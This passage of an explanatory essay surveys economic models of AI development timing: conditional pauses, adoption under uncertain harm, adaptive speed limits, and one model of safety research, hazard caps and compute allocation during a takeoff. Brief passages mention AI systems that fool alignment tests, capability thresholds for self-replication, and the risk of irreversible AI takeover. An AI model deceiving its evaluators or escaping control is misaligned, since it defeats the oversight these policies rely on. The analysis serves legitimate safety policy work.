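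Repeating the test helps only if its errors are independent. If they are, requiring two passes before launch would raise the value of the honest version from 0.746 to 0.776, but a system that can fool one test can probably fool a similar one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows formally that, in its models, a system can satisfy any of a wide class of alignment tests and still produce a catastrophic outcome, even where researchers can enforce strong guarantees. It does not show how likely training is to produce such a system, and a timing model would need that probability.

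Evidence is also worthless if nobody acts on it. Bostrom says the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision makers are willing and able to let the results change their plans. Suppose that in the two-peaked example, pressure from investors or rivals leads the developer to launch half the time after a failed test. The value of the plan then falls from 0.746 to 0.673. If the developer always launches, it falls to 0.600, which is the value of launching today.

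People can ignore good results as well as bad ones. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to go into cold water but keeps putting it off, with people deciding "not today" at each launch date. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. He thinks regulation that permits deployment once a system meets safety standards could be better than a ban in theory, but expects that regulators would struggle to write the criteria precisely enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has this difficulty, since people can disagree about whether there is a consensus that alignment methods work.

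### Starting a pause on evidence

Evidence can determine when a pause starts as well as when it ends. In a 2023 online debate among AI safety researchers and advocates, some wanted an unconditional pause, such as an immediate ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Others preferred a conditional pause, which would begin only when a model crossed a danger threshold. For example, a developer might have to stop once its model could do 80 percent of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80 percent reliability. The developer could continue only after showing that the danger would not materialize.

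The main argument for the conditional version is that a later pause gives researchers stronger models to study. Bostrom's burst of safety progress also depends on having those models. In Gan's formal version, learning later is better only if stronger models make research more productive, earlier findings would have become outdated, and the gain outweighs the risks people ran in the meantime without that knowledge.

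Supporters of a conditional pause also expect it to last longer, because clear evidence of danger would make people more willing to accept it. It should be easier to adopt, since nobody has to give up anything they are already doing, and most people can agree not to build a system that tests show to be very dangerous. A premature pause could do harm, and Bostrom lists the possibility that people would decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one when it mattered.

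An unconditional pause is simpler to explain and harder to game than a conditional one, and it doesn't depend on detecting when models become dangerous. Supporters of conditional pauses think a low threshold would trigger the pause early enough, which is true if the tests detect the dangerous ability at all. A low threshold also makes the two proposals more alike, since a threshold that current models already cross amounts to an immediate pause.

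One further reply from critics was that the losses from a pause rise along with the danger. If each new generation of models could automate another few percent of the economy, a month's delay would cost far more than it does today, and competition between countries would probably be fiercer. Pausing might then be harder just when the evidence was clearest. The other side answered that fear of risk usually influences policy more than lost growth does, citing the COVID lockdowns, but conceded that governments might come to see powerful AI as essential to national security. Neither side could measure which effect would be larger.

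The other reply was that agreements take too long to reach. Climate treaties have taken a decade or more to negotiate, and talks on nuclear arms treaties between two countries have taken several years to start and another three or four to conclude. Even a national law can take months or years to come into force after it passes. This is the better objection, but it applies to delaying preparation until the evidence arrives, not to the conditional rule itself. A test that gives a year's warning is of little use if the agreement takes four years, so governments would have to settle the threshold, the tests and the means of enforcement before any model came close to the threshold.

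## Learning about harm by using the technology

The models discussed so far treat launch as a single event and solve for when it should happen. Economists who study new technologies more often ask how fast they should spread. A society can adopt a technology in some industries first and adjust its pace as it learns. The best pace depends on whether evidence about harm builds up over time even if nobody uses the technology, or comes only from use.

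### Evidence that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to its productivity, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

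In their numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20 percent. If it is, the disaster arrives with a hazard of 5 percent a year, so after 20 years on average. The chance μ that one is still coming falls by 0.05 × μ × (1 − μ) a year while nothing happens, to 13 percent after ten quiet years and 3 percent after forty. A sector using the technology when disaster strikes has a 50 percent chance of being stuck with it. A sector should therefore switch once the extra output it would gain in a year exceeds

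μ × 0.05 × 0.5 × (the loss from being stuck).

That loss is the discounted value of the old technology's output, plus any damage that exceeds the new technology's output. Damage ranges from one to five times output across sectors, so the safest sectors switch first.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8 percent. Solving their condition for other dates gives the rest of the adoption path.

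| Growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 18 years | 35 years | 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | 9 years | 48 years | 59 years |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. It starts slowly partly because people are still learning, and partly because the two technologies begin equally productive, so there is almost nothing to gain by switching at first. Without learning, μ would stay at 20 percent and the first sector in the top row would wait 37 years instead of 18.

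The faster-growing technology is the last to reach all sectors, partly because a more productive technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when growth is close to the discount rate (4 percent here), distant benefits count almost as much as early ones, so a few years' delay loses little. This result holds only when the damage exceeds the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, faster growth favors wider adoption.

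Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on use equal to the expected damage that firms ignore. If the government can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

All of this depends on the assumption that μ falls at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave for future work the possibility that early use speeds up learning.

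### Evidence that comes only from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) changes that assumption. (Joshua Gans is not Li Gan, whose hazard model appeared earlier.) The model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If a fraction x of the economy uses a harmful technology in the first period, the chance that the harm shows up before the second period is also x, so nobody can learn about the harm unless someone uses the technology.

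If people can withdraw the technology later, the best first step is to use it everywhere or nowhere. With a chance μ of harm and a discount factor δ, using it everywhere is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

The first two terms are the average result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. This is better than never using the technology if μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from this expression.)

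In an example with invented numbers, b is 1, d is 4, μ is 30 percent and δ is 0.9. Using the technology everywhere loses 0.2 on average in the first period, because the benefit is 1 and the expected harm is 30 percent of 4, or 1.2. So without learning, nobody should ever use it. The table shows how much the source of evidence matters by comparing a test that settles the question by the second period, whether or not anyone uses the technology, with evidence that comes only from use.

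| First-period choice | Evidence comes with time | Evidence comes only from use |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.63 | 0 |
| Use everywhere, and withdraw it if harmful | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Use everywhere, with no way to withdraw it | −0.38 | −0.38 |

If people can withdraw the technology, someone who thinks it has a 30 percent chance of being harmful should wait in the first column and go ahead in the second. Going ahead loses 0.2 in the first period but brings information worth 0.63. Waiting avoids that loss but brings the information only if it would arrive without anyone using the technology. Waiting for an imperfect laboratory test is better than using the technology only if the test would catch the harm more than about 75 percent of the time.

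If people can't withdraw the technology, the answer in the second column changes from going ahead everywhere to never starting. At a slightly lower risk of 28 percent, the best plan is to begin with about 42 percent of the economy and expand if no harm appears, though this is barely better than never starting. At 20 percent, someone who could learn nothing would use the technology everywhere at once, but someone who can learn from use does best to start with about 69 percent of the economy. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use therefore leads pessimists to adopt more at first and optimists to adopt less, as Gans also finds in general.

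Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, find the same pattern in a model where each adopter keeps producing evidence long after adopting. Adopting early produces more information for later decisions, while waiting lets adopters decide with better information. Individual adopters in their model adopt too slowly because they ignore the value of their experience to everyone else, whereas firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt too fast because they ignore the harm to everyone else. Whether the market adopts too slowly or too fast depends on whether the losses from a bad technology fall mainly on its users.

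Gans's case for speed also depends on the assumption that the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the economy using the technology. Small trials often have a much better chance of detecting harm than that. If a trial in 5 percent of the economy were certain to expose any harm, it would be worth 0.58 in the example above, even if those users could never go back. That is close to the 0.63 from a test that doesn't require using the technology. If harm can be detected only through use, that is a reason to begin using the technology on some scale, but not necessarily to adopt it quickly.

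Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial. If it runs a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They show that this rule achieves the best outcome for society, while taxes on harm don't, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what they expect.

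How much people can learn about a technology's harms before it is widely used depends on the kind of harm. Gans argues that laboratory results carry over when the process under study behaves the same way outside, as with drugs and building materials. They carry over less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behavior once everyone uses it. Early trials of generative AI in schools could instead overstate the harm, since they might show students losing motivation and miss the later benefits of personalized teaching.

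### A speed limit for a firm that knows more

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Evidence arrives both as the scale grows and as time passes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It gains more than society does from success, or suffers less from failure, so it is more willing to gamble. The regulator doesn't know what the firm might learn or exactly how willing it is to gamble, and looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

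They prove that an *adaptive speed limit* is such a rule. It sets a maximum scale for each date, with no tax below the maximum and a ban above it. The regulator sets the maximum at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own evidence, and adjusts it as that evidence changes.

The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan, because the firm might know no more than the regulator. Second, the speed limit always does at least as well as that plan. Under the limit, the firm can depart from the plan only by going slower, and if a firm that is more willing to gamble than society chooses to go slower, that is good for society too. In the earlier example, society loses 3 per period from a harmful technology, the damage of 4 minus the benefit of 1. If the firm bears only half of that loss, it prefers to stop when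 it thinks the chance of harm is above 40 percent. Society should stop at 25 percent, so whenever the firm chooses to stop, society would want it to.

The drawback of this guarantee is that a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent and expects to learn nothing more would set the limit at zero, even if the firm's tests had brought the chance down to 5 percent. A tax might let such a firm go ahead, but it could also let a firm take a bad gamble. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied this problem in *Robust Technology Regulation*, using an earlier model where learning comes only from developing the technology. In that model, the worst case without a hard limit is a firm that keeps going because its evidence makes it slightly more optimistic at each step, and society's losses can grow without bound.

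The 2026 paper also proves that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never later have a reason to replace. A firm that expects the regulator to replace a rule may speed up or slow down just to influence the next one.

The theorem doesn't settle the disagreement between Acemoglu and Lensman on one side and Gans on the other, because it allows the regulator to be uncertain only about what the firm knows and wants. The regulator must still know how much it would learn from another year of waiting and from another increase in scale. In the irreversible version of the example, with a 28 percent chance of harm, the first limit would be zero if a perfect test were coming anyway and about 42 percent if evidence came only from use.

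### When one bad event ends the learning

In Gans's model, harm is a setback that people notice and then correct. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, harm is lost output, and people carry on after the disaster. The damage never exceeds five times a sector's output, so even if no sector could ever switch back, full adoption in their slower-growth case would take only 53 years instead of 43. They note that extinction may not trade off against output in this way, a question the economist Charles Jones has examined in a growth model.

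The most feared alignment failure is one that nobody could correct. If harm in the earlier example is instead a catastrophe with a loss of 100 and no second period, evidence from use has no value, because it arrives only when there is no decision left to make. Someone who uses the technology and watches for harm does no better than someone who commits in advance to using it in both periods. Going ahead is better than never starting only if the chance of harm is below 1.9 percent, compared with 39 percent when people could notice the harm and withdraw. The test that doesn't require using the technology is still worth 0.63 at a 30 percent chance of harm.

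Learning from use becomes worthwhile again if enough failures are survivable warnings. Suppose a harmful system fails in the first period, and the failure is either a catastrophe with a loss of 100 or a warning with a loss of 4 that leads people to withdraw the system. With a 30 percent chance that the system is harmful, using it is better than never starting only if fewer than about 1.5 percent of these failures are catastrophes.

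Machine learning research has run into the same difficulty. Standard methods try uncertain actions because they may turn out well, which assumes that the learner can recover from mistakes. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies a learner that can decline to act instead. The algorithm learns by acting only when it can guarantee that an error wouldn't be catastrophic, which in practice means in situations not too different from familiar ones.

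AI developers can similarly learn from use while their systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. This is the strongest argument for continuing to build and deploy current models. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the training pause that a 2023 open letter demanded looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. But the argument requires evidence from weaker systems to carry over to stronger ones, the same condition Gans sets for laboratory tests. That condition is least likely to hold at the step that matters most, when systems first become capable of failures that people can't survive.

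Warnings can also come late. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a catastrophe that is triggered when some quantity, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, passes an unknown threshold, but becomes visible only after a random delay. A catastrophe may therefore already be under way, and they call the probability of this the *legacy* of the past. This probability falls as years pass without a visible catastrophe, provided the quantity does not rise above levels already reached.

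In a simple illustration, there is a 10 percent chance that a new level of AI capability has set off a catastrophe that would take five years on average to appear. If no catastrophe has appeared after one year, the chance is still 8 percent, and after five years it is 4 percent. Developers who move up a level every few months would have little evidence about the safety of the last several levels when they chose the next.

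The best response to a high legacy depends on whether pulling back would reduce the damage. If it would, the best policy can be to retreat, wait for the legacy to fall and then expand again, possibly past the original level. If pulling back would help little, a higher legacy favors pushing further, since people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. For AI, the first policy makes sense only if people could still shut down or contain a system after it had begun to go wrong. The second policy is poorly supported unless people are already fairly sure that a catastrophe is coming, because pushing further could cause one that would not otherwise happen.

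These models are mainly about finding out whether a technology is dangerous, while alignment research tries to make it less dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee when a harmful technology can become safe over time. They assume this happens at a lower rate at larger scales, where harms are harder to fix. But to set the limit, the regulator must know that rate, which for AI depends on how productive safety research is.

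## When the productivity of safety research is unknown and delay is limited

Regulators may have to write rules for AI development before anyone knows how much safety a year of research provides. Gan considers two promises they might want to make together: a cap on the hazard of catastrophe in any month, and a limit on delay, because a rival would overtake a company that waited too long. If research is productive, a short delay is enough to meet a strict cap. If it is unproductive, meeting the same cap could take years, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

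In this model, danger builds up over a *takeoff period* instead of coming from a single launch. The period starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and delay means reaching each level of F later than a company going at full speed would.

### How safety research lowers the hazard

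At full speed, a leading company uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months whatever the rules are. Stronger models also speed up the research that produces their successors, so the company needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only 3 months to cover the second.

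Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers every later hazard. The hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of running a model of capability F and k is the step hazard of each unit of progress. Adding ln 2 to S halves both.

In Gan's scenario, S grows by 0.086 a month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power, and each month's growth removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Half of the learning needs no extra computing power, because the company learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Putting all computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, therefore makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, and S grows by 0.236 a month.

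### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs come from a worked example in which the AI Futures Project imagined what independent assessors might conclude. At full speed, the takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under a *safety-case regime*, in which assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent with the United States still ahead of China. The group was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, and gave these figures "for the sake of example". The limit on delay is 12 months, the group's estimate of China's catch-up time. All of these inputs are judgments rather than measurements.

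To set a value for safety productivity, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would produce the fall from 75 to 40 percent, with the usual 5 percent spent on safety and no growth in computing power. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent probability to 0.511. Waiting adds only 0.018 to the hazard because the early model is not very dangerous. A year of research must therefore cut the hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or 36 percent of its original value. That takes 1.03 units of knowledge, or 0.086 a month. Gan calls this the *fitted productivity* and expresses every other productivity as a multiple of it.

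This fit may make research look more productive than it is, because Gan attributes the whole reduction to a year of ordinary research. The AI Futures Project expected a safety-case regime to work partly by pushing companies to choose safer designs, spend more on monitoring and withdraw models they caught misbehaving.

The cap on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, close to the 1 percent in the AI Futures Project's example. Gan sets it so that a company slowing down just enough to stay under it would use exactly 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity. At full speed, the hazard would pass the cap in month 13 and reach 1.2 a month by the end. Because a rival could overtake at any level of capability, the limit on delay applies at every level, and the whole takeoff can last at most 30 months.

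### The minimum learning time

The final model is the hardest to make safe. Without any safety knowledge its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. The company must therefore have S of at least ln 57, or about 4.05, by the time it builds that model. This is the same as halving the hazard 5.8 times. Even with all computing power in safety research, S grows by only 0.236 a month, so the company needs at least

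4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.

Changing the order of the work doesn't help, because no schedule can produce knowledge faster than this.

If the true productivity is a fraction a of the fitted value, the minimum becomes 17.2/a months. It exceeds the 30 months available once a falls below 17.2/30, or about 0.57. At half the fitted productivity, the company would need more than 34 months, so the regulator would have to allow at least 16 months of delay instead of 12, or raise the cap to at least 0.082 a month. These figures are too optimistic because they assume the company puts all its computing power into safety research, which would leave none for building the final model.

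Gan counts a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity that the regulator can't rule out, so a 1 percent chance of very weak research matters as much as a 50 percent chance. The earlier models average over beliefs about difficulty, so an unlikely bad case has little effect on their answers. In Gan's model, such a case can make a guarantee impossible. If productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, no cap below 2.82 a month can be guaranteed with any deadline. The result therefore depends on evidence that would let a regulator rule out productivity below 0.57, and no such evidence exists yet.

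### Learn, then replay

In Gan's proof that both promises can sometimes be kept, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months and makes no progress in capability. It then follows the full-speed path exactly, a year late.

By the second phase, computing power has quadrupled, so capability research, which needed half of the original total, needs only 12.5 percent of the new one. The company can put the other 87.5 percent into safety research, where learning is still 2.59 times as fast as usual.

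This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, the year of learning adds 1.96 to S and the replay adds 2.78, and the total of 4.74 is just enough to bring the last step of development down to the cap. The threshold is 21 percent above the theoretical minimum of 0.57, mostly because the minimum ignores step hazard, which doubles the danger at the end. Nobody has shown whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

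The plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if productivity is 0.69 times the fitted value, and a 2 percent chance if it equals the fitted value. But customers get no computing power for 30 months. The next table compares the plan with two variants that leave customers some computing power during the replay.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it works | Months of learning first | Risk at the fitted productivity | Services lost over five years | Over two years |
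|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare computing power goes to safety | 0.69 | 12 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Cheapest plan if productivity is at least the fitted value | 1.00 | 7.5 | 8% | 4.1% | about half |
| Safety gets the usual 5% during the replay | 1.08 | 12 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

The second row shows the benefit of better evidence. If a regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, it could let the company learn for 7.5 months instead of 12, then use 21 percent of its computing power for capability research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. The company's customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent.

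The losses look small over five years because computing power grows so quickly that most of the value comes at the end. At full speed, services over five years are worth almost 14 times as much as those over the first two years. The percentages also exclude any value customers get from surviving.

The monthly cap does little by itself to keep the total risk low. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. At the fitted productivity, a company that slowed down only when it reached the cap would stay within both the cap and the 12-month limit on delay, and still face a 64.5 percent risk. The learn-then-replay plan also uses 12 months of delay but faces a 2 percent risk, because it learns before the danger arrives and reaches the cap only at the last moment, if at all. A regulator who fixed only the length of the delay and the monthly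 cap would leave the most important choice, when to slow down, to the company.

The length of the delay under the slow-when-necessary rule is also unpredictable. If safety research were half as productive as the fitted estimate, the rule would delay development by 33 months. Under rules that fix how a company divides its computing power, such as a minimum share for safety, the development dates stay the same however productive the research turns out to be, but the risk varies.

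Learning first also depends on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it became obsolete during the takeoff, the plan would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so it would fail in Gan's scenario.

### The value of a month

Among delays that a regulator could allow, some months are worth more than others. Suppose the company stops capability research for one month and then resumes the same path. The month adds m to its stock of knowledge, which lowers the hazard still ahead, A, by a proportion m. But the company also spends the month running its current model, which has a hazard w. The value of the month, in cumulative hazard avoided, is

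m × A − w.

This is Binder's comparison, except that the danger of waiting comes from the AI system already in use rather than from the rest of the world.

At the usual safety share, m is 0.086. Gan's formulas give the following values for a pause at different points in the full-speed takeoff.

| Month | Hazard still ahead, A | Gain, m × A | Danger of waiting, w | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
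| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of another month of pausing falls throughout and turns negative just before month 16. By then the company is running a dangerous model, and less of the hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the company moves the computing power it uses for capability work into safety research during the pause, learning is 2.16 times as fast. A month at the start is then worth 0.255, and pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If it instead gives that computing power to customers and stops dedicated safety research, pausing stays worthwhile only until month 14.8.

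### Now or later

The table assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results never go out of date. Without those assumptions, a later pause can be better. Studying stronger models may teach researchers more, as in Bostrom's multiphase model, and knowledge gained later has less time to become obsolete. But a later pause does not reduce the hazard that came before it, and the company has a more dangerous model during the pause. Pausing later is worthwhile only if the extra protection afterwards outweighs both losses.

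Gan compares 12-month pauses in which capability computing power goes to safety research. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
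| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

The last row is the only one with a real reason to wait, and waiting there lowers the risk by just three percentage points. The best start in that row is still at a low level of capability, since a company at full speed has covered less than a fifth of the scale by month 9.

The AI Futures Project criticizes fixed limits on research computing power because most of the time they gain comes at low capability levels. The group cares most about slowing down late, when the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, but learning early is still best because the knowledge is already available by then.

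The test isn't decisive, though, because Gan lets safety research become at most three times as productive. Bostrom assumes that having the actual system speeds up safety work more than tenfold, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

The monthly cap can also change the best date. The scenario's cap rules out every pause in the table. Even in the first row, the company would have to learn for 17.2 months before resuming at the usual safety share, and it has only 12. The match with the minimum learning time is a coincidence. If the cap were about three times looser, at 0.15 a month, the pause would have to start between months 13.5 and 15.8 under the last row's assumptions. Before then, the company would learn too little to protect the final models, and after that it would already have broken the cap. The best allowed start is month 13.5, with a risk of 32 percent.

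### Why the best length is zero or the whole lead

Gan also finds how long such a pause should last if the only aim is to lower the total risk. When knowledge keeps its value, a pause of δ months reduces cumulative hazard by

[(1 − e^(−mδ))/m] × (m × A − w).

The pause length δ appears only in the first part, which always grows with δ. The second part is the value of a month at the moment the pause begins. If it is positive, a longer pause is always better, so the company should use its whole lead. If it is negative, any pause makes things worse.

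A six-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with computing power moved from capabilities to safety, would lower the risk from 75 percent to 37 percent. A 12-month pause would lower it to 15 percent, and a 24-month pause, if the lead allowed it, to 3 percent.

The pause has no natural stopping point because learning reduces the danger of waiting as well as the danger ahead. After a few months both have shrunk by the same proportion, so if the first month was worthwhile, the next one is too. Bostrom's model has a stopping point because the death rate during a pause stays constant while the risk at launch falls. When some knowledge becomes obsolete, the danger of waiting shrinks faster than the danger ahead. A long pause can then be worthwhile even if a short one isn't, but the best length is still zero or the maximum.

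So the 12-month answer comes entirely from the estimate of the rival's lead. If the estimate were 18 months, the same formula would give an 18-month pause. The result also holds only if the company follows the same path after the pause that it would have followed without one, and if the calculation leaves out what customers lose. The plan with the lowest total loss in the earlier table includes 7.5 months of learning because that calculation counts customers' losses.

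### More safety research without a pause

A company can also do more safety research without slowing down by taking computing power from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same scenario to work out when this is better than taking computing power from capability research. The regulator minimizes the risk subject to a limit on the services that customers lose.

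The company could raise the share of its computing power spent on safety research from 5 percent to 14.8 percent throughout the takeoff. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that period, but the risk would fall from 75 percent to 57.7 percent and no model would arrive late. Doing most of the safety research early would lower the risk to 51 percent for the same loss. The company would start with more than a third of its computing power in safety and return to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale. Early computing power is worth less to customers because there is less of it and the models are weaker, and early knowledge protects against nearly all the danger.

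Also slowing capability research delays better models and the end of the takeoff, when the company no longer needs computing power for that research and can give it to customers. How much the second delay matters depends on whether customers could use the extra computing power. Gan considers one case where they could use all of it and another where they could use no more than their original 45 percent share. The table shows the best plans Gan found for three limits on lost services.

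| Services lost during the takeoff | Risk with no slowdown | Customers can use everything: risk and delay | Customers can use only 45%: risk and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0%, almost no delay | 50.1%, half a month |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9%, 1 month | 28.2%, 2.3 months |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1%, 2.8 months | 14.5%, 5.1 months |

None of these plans uses more than half of the 12 months available, and customers lose far less than they do when the company learns first. The smallest limit on their losses is about 0.4 percent of five-year services, compared with 4.1 percent for the learn-then-replay plan with the smallest loss at the fitted productivity. How long a company should delay therefore depends heavily on how much its customers are willing to lose. When that is very little, the best plan is to redirect computing power and hardly slow down.

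With the smallest limit on delay, capability research becomes the better source once customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all computing power after the takeoff. That threshold is sensitive to how the company divides its computing power now. If capability research already takes more than 64 percent, slowing it is better however much customers could use. Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27 percent of its computing spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. The rest went to free users and internal work as well as research, so the research share could be above or below 64 percent.

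Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research does much less harm here than it does to a promised cap. Gan has a regulator choose one fixed division of computing power without knowing which of 13 versions of the safety technology is real. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also speed up capability research, the regret is at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. Someone who knew the true productivity would choose almost the same division, because the plan that reduces risk most when research is more productive also tends to reduce it most when research is less productive. If safety work might speed up capability research, the regret rises to 5.9 points at the smallest limit with customers able to use everything, because the speedup changes how much each plan delays development and what customers lose. A regulator could therefore commit to a division of computing power now,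 but couldn't say how safe it would be.

### What the model idealizes

All the risk figures cover only the takeoff period. Gan makes the large assumption that the danger ends when the company builds an AI that outperforms top experts, perhaps because such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors. In a version of the model where the danger continues, the regulator's fixed division of computing power at the smallest limit leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

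The cap also requires assessors who can estimate the monthly hazard, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to press those assessors to call their systems safe. A minimum share for safety research avoids that problem, but companies could count capability research toward the share, because much research improves both safety and capability. The project would require companies to publish the results, so that a company doing this would have to share its capability research with competitors.

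The company in the model obeys the regulator. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, replaces it with three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies finish the takeoff in 18 months when they race. A common rule that maximized their joint gains would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one company voluntarily adopts the slower pace, its competitors slow down only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a rule for all three.

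A 69-month takeoff would miss the 12-month deadline by more than four years, far longer than any lead over a foreign rival. The fixed deadline also leaves out what that lead depends on. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), the rival starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and models, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

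A leader that spent its first 12 months learning would therefore resume development just as the rival caught up. It would pull ahead again only because Gan assumes that the rival's research is much slower. During that year the rival would also advance toward dangerous systems, which the leader's cap does not cover.

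## How values set the length

Two people can agree on how hard alignment is and how fast research is going and still want pauses that differ by 35 years, because they count different losses. Suppose both think that launching today carries a 50 percent risk and that safety work removes 8 percent of the remaining risk each year. The table shows the best delay under five sets of values. The first four rows use Bostrom's formulas, and each after the first adds one adjustment to the row above it. The last row uses the condition from Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity.

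| What counts | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | 9.6 years | 22% |
| The same, discounted at 3 percent a year | 12.6 years | 18% |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 29% |
| Also, people are moderately averse to risk | 8.8 years | 24% |
| Only whether humanity survives | 45 years | 1% |

### Discounting

Some people care less about a benefit just because it comes later. Economists call this pure time preference and represent it with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years that people could expect after a successful launch count as about 33, and the 40 years they can expect without a launch count as about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as never launching, down from 35 times as much, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 percent to 44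 percent.

A launch risks the next few decades to gain later centuries. Discounting lengthens the pause in this case because it removes nearly all the value of those centuries but leaves most of the value of the decades. The effect is strongest when research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom finds that people who don't discount should launch at once and people who discount at 3 percent should wait 29 years.

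The effect reverses if life after launch is much better than life now. Let q be how many times better it is, and p the risk at the best launch date. Bostrom's formulas imply that a higher discount rate brings the launch forward if

(1 − p) × q > 1.

The left side is the average quality of life just after a launch, counting death as zero and life today as one. If it is below one, launching makes the near future worse on average and the reward comes later, so impatient people delay the launch. If it is above one, the reward starts right away, so impatient people want to launch sooner.

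In the example, discounting shortens the pause if life after launch is more than 1.29 times as good as life before it, because the chance of success at launch is about 77 percent at that threshold. If life after launch is twice as good, the best delay is 9.5 years without discounting, 6.7 years at a 3 percent discount rate and 5.6 years at 5 percent. If safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, people who launch do so at much higher risk, and discounting shortens the pause only if life afterwards is more than 3.4 times as good.

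### Better lives and risk aversion

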